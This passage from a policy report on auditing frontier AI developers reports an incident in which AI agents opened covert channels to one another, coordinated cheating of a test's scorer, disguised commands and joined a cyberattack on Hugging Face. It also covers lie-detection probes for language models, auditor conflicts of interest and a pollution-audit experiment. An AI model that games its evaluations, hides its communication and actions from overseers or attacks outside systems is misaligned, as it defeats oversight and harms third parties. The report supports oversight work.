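| Is the model's reply a lie? | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

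A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applicants to accept or reject. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output. The next level added the raw score or probabilities behind the output, and later levels added the model's hidden layers (the stages of computation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers trained the probe 64 times on every combination of access, queries and probe size, with different random choices each time.

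#### Measuring a gap between groups

Access to the model's internals mattered least for this task, reducing the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale where the gap can run from 0 to 1. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

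#### Catching swapped answers

A developer might swap answers to make a biased lending model look fair. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how often it rated a randomly chosen swapped answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

Given only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. The raw score behind each prediction added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06 and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, while the layer between them added almost nothing. Full access therefore raised the probe's score to only about 0.69, averaged over all numbers of queries and probe sizes. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

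#### Detecting lies

For the language models, most of the benefit of internal access came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which raised the score by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly above the 0.90 of a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the score was 0.98.

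However, the probes had been trained on only one kind of lie, told by models instructed to deceive. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on other kinds, such as a model falsely denying that it knew something dangerous, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On one kind, two of the probes did no better than guessing. Extra training data often made the results on new kinds slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had fitted the original kind too closely.

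#### What the simulations leave out

The probes are a poor model of a real auditor. They had at most 200,000 parameters, answered one fixed question, and couldn't choose a query based on the last answer, read an email or interview an engineer. A low score shows only that these probes failed, since a better method might achieve more with the same access.

In other ways, the simulations were too easy. The classifiers had only five inputs. The researchers knew the correct answers and used them to train the probes, whereas an auditor at Larkfield would have no labelled examples of the new model's real lies. The study's charts also show whichever of the 64 runs did best on the test data, and a real auditor couldn't know which run that was.

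The exact numbers therefore shouldn't go into a law. The more useful result is that the access an auditor needs depends on the question, and that an auditor with deep access can still fail for lack of data. The FRONTIER Act sensibly allows for different needs by giving auditors whatever information is "reasonably necessary" for their task. It doesn't mention computing power or a minimum number of queries, so an auditor who needed to run Larkfield's model 100,000 times would have to argue that a right to use the company's "systems" included this.

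### The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can break into software through a specified weakness. Perhaps 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to break into that way, which the test's designers had not intended. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to message one another through a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many about how to cheat the test's automatic scorer. About 700 of the agents then joined an attack on the model-sharing company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

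This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. According to Goyal and colleagues, they were the only outside investigators. They were due to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, after OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in their evidence.

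#### Seven questions

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models were involved?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded questions about whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, whether similar incidents had happened before, how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. An adequacy assessor would want answers to nearly all of these questions.

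OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. By its own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July.

#### What the investigators could see

Within those limits, their access was much better than a customer's. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion.

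The investigators also couldn't query the main model involved, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The investigators could therefore study what the model had done, but not test what it would do if, for example, the tasks were possible or the instructions forbade contact with other agents.

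Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), too many to read in six days. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that some had lied. In about 7% of the transcripts, the original agents had successfully disguised a command they ran.

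#### What OpenAI could remove

The investigators could always describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and cut some context about how the main model was trained and used. It also removed part of one agent's name, apparently because it revealed the size of the agent's budget.

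Wijk and colleagues stated on the first page of their report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. This statement is useful because readers can't judge the importance of material they haven't seen.

The investigators acknowledged in a footnote that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this concern affected some of their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their conclusions. The pressure arose because OpenAI had been free to refuse the investigation. Neither money nor hostility explains it, since the investigators took no payment and praised OpenAI for its cooperation.

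In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted any information for the investigation by METR and Redwood.

### What a legal right of access would have changed

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require very large developers to give their IVO timely access on request to unredacted records, staff, systems and other information it reasonably needs. OpenAI would almost certainly count as a very large developer. If the bill had been in force and a licensed IVO had already been following the company, the Under Secretary could have ordered a special assessment after the incident.

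The investigation would have differed in several ways:

- **Scope.** The IVO could have asked about training in May, the events after 13 July, the safeguards and the planned fixes.
- **Time.** OpenAI could not have ended the work after two days, or six.
- **The main model.** The IVO could have asked to query it on an isolated computer. OpenAI would have had a good reason to be careful with a model that had just helped hack another company, but the bill allows a developer to impose reasonable security protocols, not to refuse necessary access.
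- **Missing evidence.** The IVO would have had to describe any material limit on its access in its report.
- **Pressure.** The IVO would not have needed to worry that OpenAI would stop admitting outsiders, although it might still have worried about keeping the contract.

More time would have let people check more of the work, although a legal right would not have made the transcripts shorter or the analysis agents more reliable.

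The bill is weakest when the developer and the IVO disagree about access. A developer that wrongly refuses access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and the IVO may refer the refusal to the US attorney general. But someone would then have to persuade a court that the information was "reasonably necessary", which might take months. The bill could instead require the Under Secretary to settle access disputes within, say, ten days.

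Evidence can also disappear in the meantime. On 6 July, while fixing an earlier security problem, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the software store. The company says this erased every message the agents had left there. Sections 4 and 5 of the bill require developers to keep audit reports, but not to preserve logs and models after an incident. Requiring developers to preserve them would be much easier than trying to reconstruct what happened.

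#### Access for compliance auditors

Compliance auditors would have a similar right of access to records, staff and systems, but developers could restrict how auditors used it. Larkfield could require its auditor to do all reading on the premises and forbid notes or copies. An auditor comparing hundreds of test logs from memory would probably miss things.

Security rules for an IVO must be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. IVOs must also keep each report's supporting material for at least five years, so a complete ban on copying would be hard to justify. Applying the same tailoring requirement to the compliance audit would improve it.

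### Embedded evaluators

Embedding evaluators in AI companies could solve some of these problems without a law. In September 2026, soon after the Hugging Face report, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both offered to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also supported the idea, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

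An embedded evaluator could search Larkfield's transcripts instead of asking the company to choose some. The evaluator could also follow a concern for months and talk to engineers as problems arose. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators and a company understand about the company's systems. It also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

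#### The evaluators' conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum responded to the offers within days, in an open letter whose signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. As The News International reported, the letter asked for:

- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own risk assessors
- unhindered access to the board and other governing bodies
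- freedom to publish results
- protection from retaliation
- several evaluators at each company, with different specialisms and points of view

Access to the board matters most when managers don't want to act. If Larkfield's head of product dismissed a warning about hospital networks, the evaluator could take it to the directors, who can overrule the executives. The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs access to "personnel", but it isn't clear whether that includes directors who aren't employees.

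Using several evaluators makes the audit less likely to miss a problem because one team overlooked it. It also makes retaliation less effective, since Larkfield would have to remove every evaluator to avoid criticism.

Giving evaluators employee-like access makes them less independent. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators with a large body of outside auditors, who see less but are more independent. An evaluator who eats lunch with Larkfield's engineers every day may find it harder to accuse them of carelessness. A mandate could have embedded evaluators gather evidence and colleagues who had never worked at Larkfield review their conclusions.

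### The dispute over publication

Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. According to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

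*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays the sources' claim that, until at least 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over publication. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. A week later, Anthropic announced that METR had begun work inside the company and would publish the results of its risk assessments.

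Both companies disputed parts of the story. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

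Anthropic's approach is understandable, since a firm new to frontier models could easily misread a test result. But new firms also have the least power to object. If Larkfield could veto a newcomer's report, readers couldn't tell whether Larkfield had corrected an error or suppressed a finding. Letting Larkfield comment on a draft and publishing any unresolved disagreement beside the report would deal with honest mistakes without a veto.

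#### The developers' case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to worry about leaks. Suppose Larkfield spends $3 billion on training and discovers a method that would have saved 20% of it. A rival of similar size could save $600 million by learning the method from an evaluator, and Larkfield might never be able to prove where the rival got it. A confidentiality agreement helps, but an evaluator who later joins the rival will still know the method.

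Some secrets are also dangerous to publish. If an auditor got round Larkfield's block and described how in the report, the criminals it was meant to stop could follow the same steps. Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Even ordinary access to a model carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues point to research in which people used such access to work out a model's hidden characteristics, extract its training data or train a cheaper imitation.

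The information a company most wants to hide can be what readers most need. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. For example, OpenAI cut details from the Hugging Face report about how the main model was trained. Those details might be valuable to a rival, but they would also help outsiders judge whether another model could behave the same way.

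#### Observers and exclusive contracts

Reuters also reported that one of two measures under discussion to prevent leaks was to have company employees observe embedded evaluators as they worked. Monitoring which files leave the building seems reasonable, but an engineer is unlikely to admit that a safety test was rushed with a colleague from the legal department in the room, so evaluators should at least be able to hold interviews in private.

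The other was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If this applied to individuals, an evaluation organisation could assign separate teams to Larkfield and its rivals. If it applied to whole organisations, a small group such as METR could work inside only one developer at a time. Nobody could compare developers from the inside, and each organisation would depend more on a single company.

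A law can resolve much of the conflict by requiring the auditor to write a full report for the government and a shorter one for the public. Officials would see Larkfield's training method and exactly how to get around its block, while the public would learn that the block had failed and how serious the failure was. This works only if officials can understand the full report and are willing to act on it.

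### One finding under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act uses a system of this kind. Take the IVO's finding that Larkfield should block requests for attacks, because its model can break into most small hospitals' networks. If the IVO signs its report on 1 June 2029 and everyone uses all the time available, the U.S. House of Representatives bill would lead to the following:

1. **1 June.** The IVO sends the full report to Larkfield and the Under Secretary simultaneously. Larkfield can't cut anything from the government's copy.
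2. **15 June.** Larkfield has had 14 days to tell the IVO in writing what it has done, or will do, about the recommendation. It offers to warn customers who ask for attacks, but not to block them.
3. **22 June.** The IVO has had seven days to give a signed opinion on that plan. It concludes that a warning would not be adequate.
4. **1 July.** Larkfield sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion. It also publishes its own high-level summary of the report, with a redacted copy.
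5. **10 July.** A state attorney general who has opted in to the scheme thinks Larkfield has redacted too much and asks the Under Secretary to review the cuts.
6. **9 August.** The Under Secretary, who may read the full version in private, must have decided whether the redactions were lawful.

The bill sets no general deadline for switching on the block. Unless the licensing regulations required the correction, Larkfield could apparently publish the criticism and continue as before, at least until the danger became imminent.

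#### What Larkfield could redact

Larkfield could redact the public copy only as far as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its "risk-prevention mechanisms", public safety, national security or personal privacy. It would have to describe the type of information it removed and justify the redactions.

The exception for risk-prevention mechanisms could be too broad. An adequacy assessment is largely about whether such mechanisms work, so Larkfield might argue that the exception lets it withhold the whole finding about its missing block. Regulations could let developers withhold how a safeguard works but not whether it is adequate.

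Only the Under Secretary, the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general can start a review of redactions. The IVO knows best what is missing but has no formal right to request a review. No one has to tell readers whether the redacted passages would change their view. A drafter could borrow the statement from the Hugging Face report and require the IVO to say whether the redactions affect its conclusions.

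#### What the public would not see

Larkfield must publish the IVO's report, but sections 4 and 5 don't require it to publish its own reply or the IVO's opinion on that reply. The public would learn in July that the IVO had recommended a block, but might not learn that Larkfield had refused and proposed an alternative that the IVO thought inadequate.

The same gap affects the supplemental reports that an IVO files when new information undermines an earlier conclusion, because the publication duty covers only the regular assessments. Larkfield would have seven days to respond to a supplemental report, the IVO would have another seven to judge the response, and the Under Secretary would receive both within 21 days of Larkfield getting the report. If a June report found the safeguards adequate and an August supplement withdrew that finding, customers might continue to rely on the June report.

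Journalists couldn't use freedom-of-information requests to get the assessment reports, summaries and supporting material that the Under Secretary receives, because the bill exempts them. The exemption is reasonable for trade secrets and attack methods, but it also covers material that would be safe to release. Requiring developers to publish a redacted version of every reply, opinion and supplement would largely solve this problem.

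The bill also gives the IVO no right to publish the report. If Larkfield published late or wrote a misleading summary, the IVO could complain to the authorities but might breach its confidentiality agreement by correcting the record in public. A simple amendment would have the IVO write the summary and allow it to publish the lawfully redacted version after the 30 days.

#### Imminent danger

If the IVO decided on 10 May that inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, perhaps because a gang was already using the model to attack hospitals, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and by 13 May at the latest, rather than wait for its June report.

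The Secretary could then restrict the model's development, its release or its use inside the company. A narrow order might stop ordinary customers from using the model on outside networks but let a hospital's own security team use it for defence. An order would take effect as soon as Larkfield received it, and the Secretary would have to explain in it what would end the restriction.

The IVO can only refer a case to the Secretary, who doesn't have to issue an order and must consult the Under Secretary before finding that a risk is imminent. An unwilling Secretary could therefore leave the model on sale. Requiring a written decision within a few days, with reasons sent to Congress in confidence, would make it harder to ignore a warning.

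### Compliance findings and Illinois

In the federal compliance audit, the auditor gives the report to Larkfield, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Larkfield doesn't have to answer the recommendations within a fixed time, and section 4 has no procedure for challenging redactions.

The bill is also confusing about what officials would receive. One clause requires Larkfield to send the Under Secretary the redacted audit report, and another requires it to send an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. The US attorney general and participating state attorneys general would be entitled only to the redacted version. Since any of them could sue Larkfield over a violation, it would make sense to give them the full report.

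Illinois has the same 30-day rule, and its attorney general also receives a redacted copy. Because the Illinois audit covers only compliance, the hospital finding might never appear in it.

Suppose the auditor finds that Larkfield sold a retrained model for 40 days without repeating a test it had promised to run. Under the federal bill, each day could count as a separate violation, for a maximum penalty of $40 million. In Illinois, the maximum would be $1 million if a court treated the lapse as a single first violation.

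## Who chooses the auditor and who pays

Larkfield can influence an audit report before it redacts anything, by choosing who writes it. Under the developer-pays model, the audited company picks its auditor and pays the fee. The Illinois law, the FRONTIER Act and the newest voluntary scheme all use this model. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They set no date for finishing the audits.

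The promise follows from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the six companies signed in September. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules.

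### A worked example of the conflict

Suppose an auditor charges Larkfield $3 million a year and discovers that Larkfield's safety framework is bad. If the auditor approves the framework anyway, Larkfield will renew the contract for three more years. If not, Larkfield will hire someone else, so approving is worth $9 million in fees to the auditor.

The auditor also risks getting caught. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone later proves the auditor knowingly approved a bad framework, which would cost it $30 million in lost clients and damages. The expected cost is 0.10 × $30 million, or $3 million, so the auditor still has an expected gain of $6 million from approving.

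In general, approving a bad framework pays when

n × F > p × L

where n is the number of years of fees at stake, F is the yearly fee, p is the chance of detection and L is the loss if caught.

| Years of fees at stake | Chance of detection | Loss if caught | Fees kept by approving | Expected cost | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $30 million | $3 million | $3 million | Neither |
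| 3 | 10% | $30 million | $9 million | $3 million | Approving, by $6 million |
| 3 | 40% | $30 million | $9 million | $12 million | Refusing, by $3 million |
| 3 | 10% | $120 million | $9 million | $12 million | Refusing, by $3 million |
| 5 | 40% | $30 million | $15 million | $12 million | Approving, by $3 million |

If honesty would lose an auditor three years of fees and getting caught in dishonesty would lose it $30 million, honesty earns it more only when the chance of detection exceeds 30%. With ten years of fees at stake, the two choices would earn the same even if detection were certain.

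An auditor that does a poor adequacy assessment probably has a low chance of being caught. A bad framework may never lead to a catastrophe, and if it does, the auditor can say that it made a reasonable judgement that turned out to be wrong.

The loss may be small too. The FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs from most lawsuits, so an IVO would mainly risk its licence, whose value depends on how many other clients it has. If four other clients each paid $3 million a year for three years, the licence would be worth $36 million in fees. If Larkfield were the only client, the IVO would have little to lose once it had collected Larkfield's fees. Heavier fines wouldn't help much with a small evaluator, because one with $5 million in assets can't pay a $120 million fine.

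The example counts the whole fee because a small evaluator would still have to pay its staff if the contract ended. A large firm that could move its staff to other clients would lose only its profit, perhaps $600,000 a year, and so would have less reason to give in. The example also assumes that Larkfield would certainly replace a critical auditor. If the chance were one in three, the expected loss in fees would fall from $9 million to $3 million.

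### The Gujarat experiment

Environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had the same conflict of interest. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a way to reduce it in a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a certified audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the regulator. On paper, audit teams needed new certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports.

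Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Given what they were paid, many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

#### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that qualified for these audits. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

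1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
2. **Fixed pay from a common pool.** The auditor received 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, whatever it reported.
3. **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

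#### What happened

In 29% of audits under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a pollution reading was within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a fall of about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Higher profits probably don't explain it either. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees higher than the old average, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000.

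Plants in the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the biggest cuts. They had good reason to, because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity and kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

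The researchers introduced the changes together, so they couldn't measure how much each one contributed, although other evidence suggested that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. They argue that each part depends on the others. Without back-checks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business despite the back-checks. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements has a reason to skip them.

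### What carries over to AI audits

The experiment suggests that choosing honest auditors isn't enough, since the same firms behaved differently when someone other than the client chose and paid them. It also suggests that certification and rotation can fail while the client still chooses and pays the auditor. Gujarat had both, and more than a quarter of its audits still contained a false pass.

Low prices are a warning sign in either market. If an auditor offered to assess Larkfield for $200,000 when the necessary tests alone would cost $1 million, it would probably be planning to skip some of them. A mandate could require auditors to report their fees and hours to the government so officials could spot such cases.

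#### A much smaller market

Forty-two audit firms took part in the first year of the experiment, but a frontier developer might have only three qualified auditors to choose from. Even if its auditor were drawn at random, Larkfield could stay on good terms with all three, perhaps by giving each some other work. The small number of developers also makes a similar experiment almost impossible, because if three companies used a new system and three used the old one, a single unusual company could determine the result.

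#### Weaker back-checks

A back-check works well for pollution because two teams measuring the same chemical at the same pipe should get similar numbers. Another team could also repeat Larkfield's network tests if Larkfield had kept the exact version of the model, or it could compare a sample of Larkfield's records with the auditor's notes.

A judgement that the threshold is too high would be harder to check, since two competent assessors might honestly disagree. Paying assessors for accuracy would also be risky when nobody knows the right answer. If their pay depended on agreeing with each other, both would have a reason to give the conventional opinion and keep quiet about an unusual danger.

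The U.S. House of Representatives bill lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments, which are similar to back-checks. But it sets no minimum number and doesn't require a different organisation to do them. It could require the Under Secretary to have another IVO recheck a random fifth of the findings each year.

#### Different consequences

Gujarat's plants cut pollution because an honest report could lead to severe penalties. An honest AI audit may have less effect in Illinois, where a bad report carries no penalty by itself. Duflo and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to other industries. The experiment is good evidence that letting companies choose and pay their auditors can corrupt audits, but weaker evidence that the same reforms would work for six AI developers.

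### Six remedies

| Remedy | Who chooses | Who pays | What it fixes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee and ownership rules | Developer | Developer | Bonuses for good results; shared ownership | Leaves the threat of losing the next contract |
| Limits on consulting | Developer | Developer | Pressure from other business | Fewer firms can audit |
| Rotation | Developer, which must change auditor regularly | Developer | Long, comfortable relationships | Each new auditor has to learn the company |
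| Levy and common fund | Developer or fund | All covered developers | Direct payment by the client | Somebody has to set fair fees |
| Neutral assignment | Independent body | Developers, directly or through a fund | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Poor matches; concentrated power |
| Government testing | Government | Taxpayers, or developers through a fee | Financial dependence on developers | Political pressure; secrecy; public spending |

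#### Fee and ownership rules

Besides the ban on financial interests, the Illinois legislation and the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit provisions limit how auditors are paid. A developer may pay its auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results.

These rules impose little burden and are worth having. They would stop Larkfield from offering $3 million for the audit and another $1 million for a clean report. However, Larkfield could still pay $3 million whatever the result and then hire a more lenient auditor the next year. Explicitly promising to renew the contract in return for approval would probably break the rules, but Larkfield wouldn't need to promise anything if the auditor already knew that its predecessor had been replaced for being too strict.

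Section 5 of the federal bill has no fee rule like section 4's for IVOs, which would do the more important adequacy assessments. The lead assessor must certify that the IVO has no conflicts of interest, but the regulations would define what counts as a conflict. Congress could copy section 4's ban into section 5.

Brundage and colleagues go further and call for standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. A term could require Larkfield to explain publicly why it had replaced its auditor, and let the departing auditor publish a reply. Dismissing an auditor would then be more embarrassing, but the choice would still be Larkfield's.

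#### Limits on consulting

An auditor may stand to lose more than its audit fees. If a consulting firm audits Larkfield for $3 million a year and also sells it $20 million of other services a year, a critical report could cost the firm $69 million over three years. The $30 million loss in the worked example wouldn't deter that firm from softening its report, even if it were certain to be caught.

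Evidence from credit ratings suggests the same thing. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

Desai raises the related problem of a firm auditing safety controls that it helped design. Neither the Illinois audit clause nor section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act expressly limits consulting by auditors. A very large consulting contract might count as a "financial interest", but neither text defines the term.

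A complete ban on other paid work would be simple to enforce, but it would prevent a specialist that tests Larkfield's models before release from auditing the company later, even though such testing is good preparation for an audit. A narrower rule could ban general consulting and safeguard design but allow independent model tests, and require the auditor to publish what it earned from each.

#### Rotation and guaranteed terms

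A rotation rule requires the developer to change auditors after a fixed period. Suppose Larkfield must do so every three years but can still end the contract after any year. In the first year, the auditor has two more years of fees at stake, or $6 million. This falls to $3 million in the second year and nothing in the third. If the expected cost of getting caught is $3 million, the auditor profits from approving a bad framework in the first year, breaks even in the second and loses money in the third.

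Larkfield could instead give its auditor a guaranteed, non-renewable three-year contract. The auditor would then receive $9 million whatever it wrote, so criticizing Larkfield would not lose it any fees from the company. The guarantee would also give a small evaluator enough security to hire staff. But a lazy auditor would be harder to remove, so the law could let Larkfield ask an outside official to end the contract for poor work.

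Either kind of rotation brings in a new auditor who can read the old files and may notice what the previous one missed. But the new auditor has to learn how Larkfield works, which could take months, and the company may run out of qualified auditors. If only two could audit a developer of Larkfield's size, they would keep replacing each other and might avoid reporting each other's mistakes.

#### A levy and a common fund

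Under a levy, Larkfield would pay into a shared fund instead of paying its auditor directly. If five developers each needed $3 million of auditing a year, the fund would need $15 million. Each could pay an equal share of $3 million, the same as under the developer-pays model. Back-checks costing another 20% would raise the share to $3.6 million. Charging by revenue would be easier on smaller developers, but a small developer with a dangerous model may need as much auditing as a large one.

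Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent nonprofit run a pooled fund for assessments, with advice from industry and civil society. An independent manager would help with the antitrust concerns that can arise when competitors pool money. The fund would also set minimum qualifications for assessors, including experience of trying to defeat AI safeguards, and approve assessment methods that could change with the technology. The AI Safety Fund, which AI developers helped to finance, is a precedent because an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, initially ran it.

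Developers that dislike a voluntary fund's auditors can stop contributing, so a compulsory levy would be safer. The FRONTIER Act already charges large developers a registration fee, with a penalty of $10,000 a day for late payment, but the money may cover only the cost of registration. Congress could widen the fee to pay for audits.

Pooling the money does little to protect auditors' independence if developers still choose who receives it. Larkfield's auditor would be paid from the fund, but it could still lose its next contract if it wrote a critical report. The fund's managers would also have to set fees high enough to pay for thorough audits without wasting money.

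#### Assignment by a clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit and supervise private auditors and neutrally assign them to audits. Pooled fees from developers that opted in would fund the system.

If the clearinghouse had six accredited auditors, two might have conflicts of interest with Larkfield, a third might be fully booked, and a fourth might have no cybersecurity specialists. The clearinghouse could then draw one of the remaining two at random. Larkfield could object, for example if the auditor also advised a close competitor, but the clearinghouse would decide.

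Assigning auditors removes the most important part of the conflict because approving Larkfield's framework would no longer help the auditor get the next contract. It would also help small evaluators that can't afford sales staff. A shortage of willing auditors seems unlikely if the fee is fair. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered in both years than the new system needed.

Making assignment by a clearinghouse optional is wrong for a mandate, because a developer that wanted a lenient auditor could stay out. The choice of auditor would also be only as independent as the clearinghouse. An administration that controlled the clearinghouse could assign friendly auditors to companies it liked, much as it could misuse a licensing system.

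#### Government testing

When the government does the testing, no private auditor is involved unless officials hire one as a contractor. The United States already has a voluntary version of government testing. Newsday (2026) reported in June on an executive order that lets the government examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release.

Officials don't need Larkfield's business, but their results may be secret. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained in August that the White House's AI framework wouldn't reveal its criteria or the companies it covered, and that outsiders couldn't check the results. In September's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked President Trump to publish the framework. Secret results may help officials protect the country, but customers and insurers can't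 use them.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, would also need a bigger budget. Assessing five developers at $3 million each would cost $15 million a year, one and a half times its whole budget. Political pressure is another difficulty. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, which is partly why it wants agencies to oversee private auditors.

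The Center for Democracy and Technology mentions another possibility, a single independent or semi-independent testing body. Larkfield couldn't shop around for an auditor if only one organisation did the work, but that organisation's blind spots would affect the assessment of every developer.

### Combining the remedies

Guaranteed terms are probably the best place to start because they need no new institution. Illinois could require a three-year contract that the developer can end only with the attorney general's consent, and bar auditors from serving consecutive terms with the same developer. Together with the existing fee rules and a limit on consulting, these requirements would remove most of the money Larkfield could use to influence its current auditor.

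The auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. It would know that its contract with Larkfield was ending and that other developers were reading its reports. If those developers could choose their own auditors, a gentle report on Larkfield might help it win its next client. Only assigning auditors across the whole market would remove this incentive, so assignment fits most naturally in the federal bill, which covers every very large developer. A compulsory levy could pay the assigned IVOs.

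Someone would still have to check the IVOs' work. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. This body could run the back-checks. It should not employ people from the IVOs it checks, but it may struggle to find anyone else in a field with a few hundred specialists.

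## What earlier audit mandates did to the market for auditors

Gujarat's pollution regulator knew which plants had to buy an audit, so auditors there had plenty of customers. Other mandates have produced much less business, or plenty of business and weak reports. Four of them show how the details of a law affect how many companies buy audits, what they pay, who gets the work and whether the audits find anything:

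- New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring software
- the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms
- the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which expanded the audits of US public companies
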